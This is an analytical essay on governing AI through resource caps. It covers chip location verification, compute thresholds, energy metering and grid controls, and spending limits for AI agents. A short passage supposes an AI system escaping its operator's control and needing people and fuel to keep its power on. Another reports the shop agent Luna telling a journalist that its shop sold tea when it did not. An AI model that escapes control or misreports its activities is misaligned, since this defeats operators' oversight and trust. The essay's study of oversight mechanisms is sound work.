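A chip that could prove its own location would remove much of this guesswork. The leading proposal uses the speed of light, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends a signal to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key that identifies it, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

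distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves very little, because a nearby chip on a congested network would also answer late. A smuggler can delay a signal but can't speed it up, so cheating can only make a chip look further away than it is, unless someone manages to extract the chip's key and answer from another machine.

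A smuggled chip may not respond to a location check, but officials would still know which chip had stopped responding and who had bought it. CNAS recommends location checks partly because they would produce data on the scale of smuggling, which would replace the assumed detection rate with something closer to a measurement.

The cost looks small next to the value of the chips. Transformer cites estimates of under $1 million to update the chips' built-in software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, but nobody has run it across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may want it to fail.

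The industry has resisted proposed tracking requirements, which the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, described in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the requirements, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Another objection is that, even if the requirements are feasible, foreign customers may distrust chips that report to Washington and buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei instead. This would weaken the concentration of supply that makes tracking possible.

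The proposed requirements are in the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025. By early December 2026 it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland says the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which accepts "periodic on-site audits" as a sufficient security mechanism and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners who can predict an inspection can move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound and applies to chips already in use. Tom's Hardware reports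 that some companies removed the processors from their servers after an inspection.

Nvidia has announced, on its own initiative, that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the US (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This would give auditors a continuous record instead of an occasional visit. But the customers operate the machines the software runs on, so the record's reliability will depend on how well it is protected against tampering.

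### Counting operations

The case for quantifiability needs less help from customs officers. Engineers can estimate the operations in a training run from two numbers that any developer knows: how many parameters the model has (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and how many tokens, or fragments of text, it learns from. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the standard approximation:

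training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. The computer first multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The approximation leaves out a smaller number of operations that depends on the length of the text.

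A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. It falls below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53, above which developers of frontier models must meet transparency and reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million. Neither law forbids training runs above its threshold.

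An inspector can check a declared total in two ways, using either the formula above or the number of chips and their running time. A developer who understates the number of tokens would also have to explain why the chips were busy for so long. Governments don't yet make this comparison. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that EU, US and UK policies have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

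Chips could in principle count their own operations. An H100 already has internal counters that do this, but its makers intended them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's low-level software can access them. Ansari says tamper-resistant metering needs further research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to get it into enough chips. Until then, outsiders will mostly have to take FLOP totals on trust, even though the quantity is well defined.

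### How a fixed threshold drifts

Even a perfectly measured total changes its meaning over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with fewer operations, so 10^25 FLOP buys a better model each year. "Effective compute" adjusts for this by asking how many operations the same result would have taken with the methods of some starting date. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years

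effective compute = actual FLOP × g^t

If the yearly gain, g, is threefold, a developer who stays just below a fixed threshold has nine times the effective compute after two years. But nobody knows g with any precision. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates of roughly two to six, and because the gains compound, the range of possible effective compute widens quickly.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
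|---|---|---|---|
| **Twofold** | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **Threefold** | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| **Sixfold** | 6 | 36 | 216 |

To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the compute limit each year. With a threefold annual gain in efficiency, a threshold of 10^25 would need to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. If the true gain were sixfold, that new limit would still allow four times as much effective compute as lawmakers intended. If it were twofold, the limit would restrict developers whom lawmakers had not meant to cover.

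Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari describes, instead recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. This makes sense if the purpose is to single out the leading developers, whose training runs have been growing by a factor of four or five each year. If the purpose is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, the threshold has to fall. The AI Act allows for updates but contains no formula for them, so regulators will have to decide each time which purpose the threshold should serve.

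### What a training total leaves out

Training is only part of the computation behind what an AI system achieves. Running a trained model, known as inference, takes about two operations per parameter for every token, a third of what training takes. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens will therefore have used as much compute for inference as for training once it has processed 30 trillion. If it answers a billion queries a day at 1,000 tokens each, that takes 30 days.

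This extra compute can also make the model more capable. It can reason at greater length before answering, or try a problem many times. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and somebody can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.99^k

which is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300. The training total is the same throughout. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if it can use enough inference. That is an illustration and not a measured result, but it puts the same capability on either side of the EU's line.

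Inference on this scale can take a lot of compute, which limits how far it undermines a threshold. Ansari notes that it sometimes takes as much as a small training run. The returns also diminish. In the example above, raising the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent takes 159 more attempts, for a total of about 459. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a similar pattern in real models, where each equal gain in accuracy tends to require multiplying compute by the same factor.

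Ansari finds that none of the EU, US and UK thresholds covers inference. This gap results from what lawmakers chose to count. A cap on the number of chips a company holds, or on the chip-hours it rents, covers both training and inference because they use the same hardware. Cloud companies already measure inference well enough to bill for it. Ansari judges that 15 of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference already have commercial technology behind them. But Ansari assumes a cooperative provider in these ratings, and considers none of the 20 adequate against a well-equipped state running its own models. Checking individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run does.

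Distillation creates a different gap, because a developer can use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one to imitate it at much lower cost. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of such output takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Unless the rules also count the computation used to produce the training data, the small model appears to come from a modest training run. It may lack some of the large model's abilities. A cap that prevented the large run would also prevent the copy, since the large model has to be trained first. The gap opens once a regulator has allowed one company to exceed the limit and other people can query its model.

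Thresholds can also fail when a training run goes undetected. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that newer training methods could let developers spread large runs over scattered hardware that existing proposals would not require them to register. Rahman proposes registering smaller clusters and tracking the chips themselves, and advocates of inspection would add visits to check those registers. These measures could restore oversight, but they would rely on the same kind of record that left 50,000 of Megaspeed's processors in doubt.

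### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her case, the thresholds assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk that the evidence doesn't support. More compute need not mean more risk, because risk also depends heavily on how people use a model after training. Efficiency gains, inference, distillation and the small training run behind AlphaFold 2 all support her argument.

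Defenders accept much of this. Pistillo and colleagues regard thresholds as a practical device, but want regulators to test what models can do and to keep monitoring them after release. Erben and colleagues propose detailed rules for measuring training compute and updating the EU's limit, but acknowledge that enforcement for inference is an open problem. They defend thresholds as a filter. A developer usually knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, when there is no model to test yet, and counting FLOP takes much less work than a full evaluation. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork, and later tests can correct the mistake.

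Hooker's objections weaken the case for using a compute threshold as a filter less than the case for using it as a cap. A regulator who uses a threshold to decide which models to examine can add other triggers, such as the number of users or a worrying test result. Under a cap, the regulator allows or forbids runs by compute alone, with no later test to clear a harmless project that exceeds the limit or stop a dangerous one that stays below it. The EU and California have so far used training compute only to decide who must answer questions, so their experience can't show how well a cap would work.

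## Energy

Undeclared chips still need electricity, and an electricity company usually measures it. Energy has the best unit of any resource an AI system uses, because a kilowatt-hour from a gas turbine runs a chip for as long as one from a solar panel. An inspector can therefore add up supplies regardless of source. Energy is also conserved, so if two meters on the same line disagree by more than their known errors and the losses in the cable, something between them is drawing power.

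Commercial meters carry an accuracy class. A class 0.5 meter has an error of at most 0.5 per cent over its normal working range, and large customers often have class 0.2 meters. The supplier loses money if a meter reads low and the customer overpays if it reads high, so both have a reason to test it.

A grid connection limits a site's power, the rate at which it uses energy, so it caps a rate and not a total.

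### Small users and large ones

A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws 25.5 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other equipment bring a site's total power to about 1.3 times that of the computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so this cluster would need about 33 MW. The Texas grid operator estimates that a megawatt supplies about 250 homes at peak demand. The cluster would therefore use as much power as about 8,300 homes, while a single server, with its cooling, would use as much as about three and could be mistaken for a small business based on its power use.

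An authority watching for frontier training can therefore expect to notice the sites where it happens. It would not notice a few extra servers at one of them, because an error of 0.5 per cent at the 33 MW site equals the power used by about a dozen servers, or 100 chips.

Electricity companies can find small users who steal power. In November 2025 Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had identified 13,827 premises where cryptocurrency miners were using electricity illegally, and put its losses since 2020 at about $1.1 billion. That averages about $80,000 per site, enough to run an eight-chip server for almost nine years at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A utility can discover the theft by comparing what a substation sends down a line with what the customers' meters record. But the comparison only reveals electricity that nobody has paid for, so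 it can't identify a developer who pays the bill.

Energy is even less useful for limiting one running agent. Most agents send requests to a model in a data centre, where the same chips serve many users at once, so no electricity meter measures the agent alone. The agent's operator must rely on estimates of energy per request, and Maksimov's *Information Is Power* shows how widely these vary. A 2023 estimate for ChatGPT was about 3 watt-hours. Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a typical request to a later model, but 2.5 to 40 for a long one, and Google gave 0.24 for Gemini. The figures cover different models, equipment and lengths of text, so all of them may be reasonable.

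An agent that makes 10,000 requests a day would use 3 kilowatt-hours a day if each request took 0.3 watt-hours, and 400 kilowatt-hours if each took 40 watt-hours. The operator's bill lists the number of tokens and the cost, and a cap on either would be more precise than a cap on energy. An operator that runs the model on its own server can at least measure the power at the socket and unplug the server.

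### Estimating power from the air

Epoch AI tracks large data centres without access to their meters. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier work. They then study the images alongside permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

Cooling equipment provides much of the evidence. AI data centres produce so much heat that operators put cooling units on the roof or around the building. TechSpot explains that analysts can identify the type of unit there and count the units and their fans. Since almost all the electricity turns into heat, the amount of cooling indicates how much power the site can use. It doesn't show how much the site is using today, and an owner could install cooling long before the chips arrive. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth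 with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse satellite images, which makes its estimates harder for others to check.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has 237 MW of computing equipment with the capacity of 199,000 H100s. It lists Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as the user, but marks this as speculative. The researchers could estimate the site's power from outside more easily than they could identify its user.

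### The grid connection as a gateway

Large data centres must request grid power, often years in advance, so a grid operator can hold up their connection, as happened in Texas. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. His stated concerns were electricity supply, water and the effect on local communities, not the risks of AI. ERCOT stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, there was no public sign by 28 November that it had lifted the pause.

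The pause did not apply to sites that generate their own power. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) gives the example of a gas plant that Chevron plans to build in West Texas solely for a Microsoft data centre. Sites of 25 to 75 MW only had to complete a survey, because ERCOT has no authority to stop them, and smaller sites did not have to complete one.

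On-site generation avoids the grid operator but may still need other approvals. Collins notes in *Abbott puts the brakes on data center permits* that the state's environmental agency issues permits for on-site power plants and emergency generators. On 21 September, Abbott ordered the agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, so for about eight weeks the state was restricting both grid power and on-site generation. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found some construction permits still going through in October despite the order, after which the agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system. By 16 November the agency was issuing permits again.

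The power to refuse a connection also helped the state get information. *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs) reports that Texas regulators asked 377 data-centre firms about their power and water use before the pause, and only 28 replied. During the pause, ERCOT received answers from 93 per cent of 465 projects. The two surveys went to different groups, so the comparison is imperfect, but a rise from 7 to 93 per cent is hard to explain without the threat of losing a connection.

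Applications to connect to the grid are a poor guide to how much power data centres will use. In August, the queue in Texas came to 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The state grid's record peak was 91 gigawatts. ERCOT, the grid operator, later excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study. Developers may also apply in several places for one project. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* explains that a 2025 state law requires large applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas.

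Cutting power to a running site is harder than refusing it to a new one, because data centres have backup power. Maksimov recounts that voltage fluctuations in Virginia caused 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generators. The computers presumably kept running. An authority that wanted to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity would also need to control the generators and their fuel.

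### What data centres have to report

The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable energy to a central database every year. A site with about 390 H100s would meet this threshold. The following comparison of the European and Texan thresholds uses the earlier assumptions about GPT-4's training.

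| H100 chips | Site power, with cooling | Time to repeat GPT-4's training | Rule that begins at about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 kW | 267 years | None |
| 390 | 650 kW | 5.5 years | EU annual reporting |
| 15,000 | 25 MW | 52 days | Texas survey |
| 45,000 | 75 MW | 17 days | Texas connection pause |

A cluster just too small to fall under the Texas survey could repeat GPT-4's training in under two months. The Texas thresholds serve to protect the grid, but an authority concerned with AI would have to set much lower ones.

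The European reports give annual totals for a whole site. In *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) note that the international standards for measuring data-centre efficiency don't separate AI from other computing. They also cite legal analysts who read the EU AI Act as requiring developers of general-purpose models to report a model's known or estimated energy consumption. An inspector could use that figure as another check on a declared training total.

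US reporting is much more limited. Developers tell the local utility their peak demand when they apply for a connection, but they don't have to publish their energy use in any standard form. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators in which only Google disclosed the electricity used by its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, is running a voluntary pilot survey of 196 operators in three regions. It has said a mandatory national survey will follow, though no law requires one.

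Reliability standards are mandatory for grid companies but not for data centres, because they are customers. Most data centres have no real-time monitoring equipment that the grid operator can use. After a disturbance, engineers often have to work from recordings made near the site instead of at it.

Better recordings might show what kind of work a data centre is doing. During training, power can jump or fall in less than a second as thousands of chips switch together between calculating, exchanging results and saving progress. Power for inference is steadier and follows users' daily activity. Maksimov wants operators to report the two separately so that grid companies can plan for the swings. Those companies would also like the swings smoothed out, but the batteries that do this would make training harder to recognise.

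### More computation from each joule

Even a complete record of a site's energy use says little about what its computers did. The same kilowatt-hour can train a model, stream films or process hospital records. It doesn't even fix the amount of computation, which depends on the chips:

computation = energy × operations per joule

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100's peak efficiency at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. On the earlier assumptions, 20,000 H100s at a 33 MW site would use about 31 gigawatt-hours to repeat GPT-4's training. An inspector who knew only that total, and assumed that every joule went into an H100 running at its peak, would estimate 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly eight times the true figure, because much of the energy goes to cooling and other equipment and the chips run well below their peak speed. The estimate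 is still an upper limit, provided that the site has no chips more efficient than the inspector assumes.

That ceiling keeps rising. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40 per cent a year. Under a fixed energy cap, the computation available after t years would be 1.4^t times the original amount:

| Years after the cap | Computation allowed, relative to the start |
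|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 29 |

To hold computation constant, a regulator would have to lower the energy cap by about 29 per cent every year, and by more to offset better training methods. Chips already in a building don't become more efficient, so a fixed cap allows more computation only as owners replace them. Efficiency at a single site can rise faster than the average. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 395 MW of equipment and the computing capacity of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028, a 2.7-fold increase in computing per megawatt over about two years.

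Tanner and colleagues note that data-centre workloads across the industry nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019, while power demand stayed roughly flat. An energy cap set in 2015 at that year's level of use would hardly have restricted that growth. Recently, demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency. The record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a fixed cap would now restrict the largest developers, although it would still allow more computing over time as efficiency improves.

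### Energy regulators and AI safety

One argument for giving energy regulators a role in AI safety is that large data centres already need permission to connect to the power supply. Before approving a connection, a regulator could require the developer to disclose who will use the computers and whether they will train frontier models. A separate authority with expertise in AI could check the answers, and the site would get power only if it passed. Later, the regulator could require notice of major changes and reduce the site's power supply in an emergency.

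Controls on electricity would depend on substations and switches, so they might still work after software controls had failed. An AI system that escaped its operator's control would need people, fuel and equipment to keep its power on. Arranging these would take time, and somebody might notice meanwhile.

Utilities have distinguished between uses of electricity before. Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, has a special rate for cryptocurrency mining of 50 kilowatts or more. With two hours' notice, it can limit these customers to 5 per cent of their recent peak for up to 300 hours a year. It can also impose different connection costs on a customer if it finds, within five years of connecting them, that they concealed mining. A rule about training frontier models would be harder to enforce, because a data centre may switch between training and inference on the same chips in an afternoon, and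 the customer renting the chips may not tell the owner which it is doing.

Energy regulators have no expertise in AI and may have no legal power to ask about it. A power cut could stop hospital or banking systems in the same building. As with controls on compute, officials could abuse these powers, and developers could split up their work or go abroad.

A trial at an Oracle data centre offers some support to both sides. Tanner and colleagues report that, during a period of strain on the grid, software slowed or paused less urgent AI jobs and cut the site's power by 25 per cent for three hours without reducing the quality of service. An operator can therefore reduce power without shutting everything down. But the software also sent users' requests to data centres in other regions, and computation might move in the same way under any cap that applied to only one grid.

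Requiring disclosure before a site connects to the grid looks like the most useful part of the proposal. The requirement applies while the site is still being planned, and Texas has shown that developers will answer questions to get power. Emergency cut-offs seem less useful as long as sites have their own generators.

### Rating energy as a resource to cap

The ratings below use the scale from Sastry and colleagues' table, but they are judgments based on the evidence above, not results from their paper.

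| Property | For an operator | For an outside authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantifiability** | High for its own machines; low for an agent using a hosted model | High for a whole site; low for one AI job |
| **Detectability** | High on its own premises; low elsewhere | High at tens of megawatts; low for a single server |
| **Excludability** | High for its own machines; low if the agent can run elsewhere | Medium, because on-site generation can replace the grid |
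| **Supply concentration** | High, because one connection usually supplies a site | Medium, because each region has few grid operators but anyone with fuel or sunlight can generate power |

The medium rating for excludability is the most debatable. It would be high in a country that controlled grid connections, generator permits and fuel, and low where a developer could install gas turbines without approval.

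## Money

A developer that lacks chips or electricity can usually buy them, so a record of its payments covers several resources at once. Money is also easy to count exactly. An electricity meter may be off by half a per cent, but a bank deposit is itself an entry in the bank's books, so there is no physical quantity to mismeasure.

For a single account, the accounting identity should therefore balance exactly. If an agent's account starts the month with $2,000, receives $750 and pays out $1,130, it must end the month with $1,620. Even a one-cent difference means somebody has made a mistake or cheated.

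This exactness applies only within an institution's own books, and each bank vouches only for its own entries. When a customer withdraws $300 in cash, the bank's accounts still balance, but nobody records where the notes go afterwards. An inspector can't trace them by looking for a matching surplus or shortage elsewhere, because money isn't conserved as energy is. A bank that lends $10,000 adds it to the borrower's account without taking it from any other depositor. Institutions also define the unit, since a dollar is whatever the US authorities and the banks accept as one.

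### Four kinds of money

Bank deposits are the easiest form of money to cap, because the bank knows who owns each account and can block payments. Cash is the hardest, because anyone who holds a banknote can spend it and an authority has to find the note before seizing it.

Cryptocurrencies fall between these extremes. Most run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update together and that anyone can read. An outsider can see that an address on the ledger received $40,000 but not who controls the address. Analysts often learn this only when the money passes through an exchange that has identified its customer. A few cryptocurrencies also hide the amounts and addresses.

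A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze the coins at any address. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze coins, so anyone who knows an address's private key (a secret number that authorises payments) can spend the coins there. Its price also changes, which complicates a cap set in dollars. An agent holding ten coins worth $90 each is within a $1,000 limit, but if the price rises to $120, it will exceed the limit without having done anything.

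These ratings, which are judgments, are for an outside authority.

| Property | Bank deposit | Cash | Freezable stablecoin | Other cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantifiability** | High | High once somebody finds it | High | Medium, because prices move |
| **Detectability** | High | Low | Medium | Medium, or low if the ledger hides transfers |
| **Excludability** | High | Low | High at a known address | Low, except at exchanges |
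| **Supply concentration** | Medium | Low once it circulates | High | Low |

### Identification, reports and aggregation

Governments use banks to monitor who holds money and how it moves. Before opening an account, a bank must identify the customer, a duty known as "know your customer". If the customer is a company, the bank also tries to identify the people who own or control it. The bank reports large cash transactions to the government whatever their purpose, and smaller transactions that look suspicious.

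In the United States, banks have long had to report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day. If a customer deposits $4,000 in the morning, $3,500 at noon and $3,000 before closing, no single deposit reaches the threshold, but the bank must report the $10,500 total if it knows the deposits are for the same person. The rule also covers deposits that other people make on the customer's behalf, which is similar to counting wells that a farmer registers in his cousins' names. Splitting payments to avoid a report is itself an offence. But the bank can combine only the transactions that it sees and knows to be connected.

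The $10,000 threshold drifts in the opposite direction to a compute threshold. It dates from the early 1970s, when that amount was worth more than $70,000 in today's money, so inflation has brought transactions that are much smaller in real terms within the rule.

These procedures identify an account's owner, who may not be the one deciding on the payments. Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that AI agents cannot legally hold assets, so any bank account an agent uses must be in a person's or company's name. Pearson is mainly concerned with "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can trace to an accountable person or institution. One proposal is to make agents register and present a cryptographic credential when they open an account or buy computing power. Compliant businesses could then refuse to deal with agents without one.

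Pearson concedes that an agent could pay a person to open an account for it, and that registration would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. The essay's stronger point is that agents need compute, hardware and energy, which people sell for ordinary money. Even an agent with a hidden fortune would have to convert it into ordinary money to buy them. An authority may therefore detect a large purchase from a cloud provider even if it can't see the fortune.

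### How much illicit money authorities recover

Efforts against money laundering show how well financial gateways work when people try to avoid them. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) cites a figure from Europol, the EU's police agency, that about 2 per cent of criminal proceeds are confiscated. Compliance Week's *FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role* says that authorities intercept 1 to 2 per cent of a $4 trillion black economy, or $40 billion to $80 billion, and attributes this to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. An older estimate of less than 1 per cent still circulates, although *Igniting Global Asset Recovery*, from the London security think tank RUSI, calls it outdated.

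All these percentages divide a sum that authorities can count by an estimated one. In Britain, for example, the Home Office put recoveries at £284.5 million in 2025, according to AMLP Forum. VinciWorks' *Asset recovery is UK's real AML test in 2026* repeats an estimate that £700 billion of dirty money may have passed through the British economy over seven years. That averages £100 billion a year, which would make the recovery rate about 0.3 per cent. But the estimate covers money passing through the country, so it may count the same pound more than once and include the proceeds of crimes committed abroad. Comparing 0.3 per cent with Europol's 2 per cent therefore doesn't show that British police are worse at their jobs.

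A recovery rate is also lower than a detection rate. The Basel Institute on Governance points out that money may disappear after investigators detect a transaction but before they can seize the funds. VinciWorks reports that Britain recovers about 28 per cent of the money it freezes. If that share applied to Europol's figure, authorities would be freezing about 7 per cent of criminal proceeds and detecting a larger, unknown share. FATF's assessments rely less on guesses about the size of the black economy, because they grade how well each country's system works. FATF (2025) found that more than 80 per cent of jurisdictions had low or moderate effectiveness in recovering assets.

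Public ledgers might make cryptocurrency easier to recover. According to Digital Today, Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, claims that authorities recovered 11 per cent of illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, 55 times the rate for traditional assets. Binance has an interest in that conclusion. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, has said that other Binance statistics on illicit funds left out the proceeds of hacking and ransomware.

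### Caps on spending, balances and income

An agent's operator knows which accounts to add up but must still decide what to cap, and the obvious choice can fail once the agent earns income.

Suppose an operator lets an agent run a shop and limits its losses to $1,000. The cap applies to net outflow, which is what the agent spends minus what it earns. If the agent earns back a fraction r of every dollar it spends, then

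total spending ≤ cap ÷ (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. At 1 or above, the cap no longer limits spending at all.

| Earned back from each dollar spent | Total spending allowed by a $1,000 net cap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 |
| 50 cents | $2,000 |
| 90 cents | $10,000 |
| $1 or more | Unlimited |

The agent can spend far more than $1,000 without making a profit, and if it does make one, its budget grows. An agent that starts with $1,000, makes 5 per cent on its spending each week and reinvests everything would have about $12,600 after a year. By then it would have spent about $233,000 without using any of its loss allowance.

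A cap on gross spending closes this gap by counting every payment and ignoring income. The $500 limit in RSIGym worked this way, although agents there had no income. A shop with such a cap will eventually have to stop buying stock until somebody renews the budget, even if the shop is doing well. This is inconvenient for the business, but each renewal gives the operator a chance to review what the agent has been buying.

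A balance cap limits how much the agent can save for one large purchase but, like any cap on a holding, not how much it spends in total. An agent that earns and spends $5,000 a day can end every day with an empty account. The agent could also keep its balance low without giving up resources by buying cloud credits or stock in advance. An income cap slows the agent's growth but doesn't stop it from spending the money it started with, and it misses income paid into an account the operator doesn't know about. For an agent that runs a business, the safest arrangement is probably a gross spending cap, with all revenue going to an account the agent can't draw on.

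A spending cap needs a separate rule for credit, because a cap that counted only cash payments would not include a debt until it fell due. In the simulated warehouse in *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, an agent can borrow cash now and repay it later.

Operators have to leave some slack in an agent's budget because the cost of the same task varies between runs. On the same coding problem, an agent's most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). A budget large enough for the most expensive run would leave about half the money unspent after the cheapest, and the agent could spend it on something else.

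Agents can't yet set their own budgets reliably. Using records of tasks, Lin and colleagues repeatedly asked five leading models how much more they would need to spend. On every kind of task, all five underestimated more often than they overestimated. On tasks that ended in failure, they usually still predicted success after using 60 per cent of the budget. Stopping whenever the model predicted failure saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens on failed attempts, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An operator could use these forecasts to reduce waste, but the spending cap shouldn't depend on them.

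### What agents have earned

In June 2025, Anthropic described letting a modified version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the agent to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost. The Wall Street Journal later tried a similar vending business in its newsroom and ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed substantial human support, even with better tools.

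Andon Labs, the company that worked with Anthropic on the shop, has since given agents larger businesses. It put $100,000 in a bank account for an agent called Luna, which runs a shop in San Francisco. Co-founder Lukas Petersson says that earlier agents kept buying when they were nearly bankrupt, but Luna keeps better track of its money. He told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real businesses without a human making the decisions, and that he doesn't think humans could do much better.

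There is little public evidence of profit to support this. Luna told Sherwood News that the shop's margin on sales covered rent, operating costs "and hopefully profit". PYMNTS reports that Luna also told a journalist the shop sold tea when it didn't, so an operator should take financial figures from bank records rather than rely on Luna's account.

Andon Labs also has an agent running a café in Stockholm, where bad orders and excess stock cost real money. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the company calls the café a controlled experiment, not a commercial venture, and formally employs all the staff. These trials show that agents can bring in revenue, but not how much an agent would earn without a company behind it. Even a shop that recovers only 90 cents of every dollar it spends can spend ten times its cap on net spending.

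### What a fixed sum buys

Processing a million tokens with a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. GPT-3.5 is now far behind the best models, so recent studies track the price of more demanding work.

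In September 2026, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. For five tests of mathematics, science and game skills, its researchers found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, counting the tokens each model used as well as the price per token. In one of their examples, given in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 model answered difficult science questions at a certain level of accuracy for $0.30 each in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that accuracy for $0.0004 per question.

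Other methods give slower rates of decline. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a five- to tenfold fall each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses regression to estimate how list prices changed for models of equal capability, and finds a fall of only about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The whole decline came from better models entering the market at similar prices, and Zhu's price index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

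The following table shows how much more of the same quality a fixed budget would buy if each rate continued.

| Estimate | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| **Zhu** | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| **Gundlach and colleagues** | 5 to 10 times | 25 to 100 times |
| **Epoch AI** | 13 times | 169 times |

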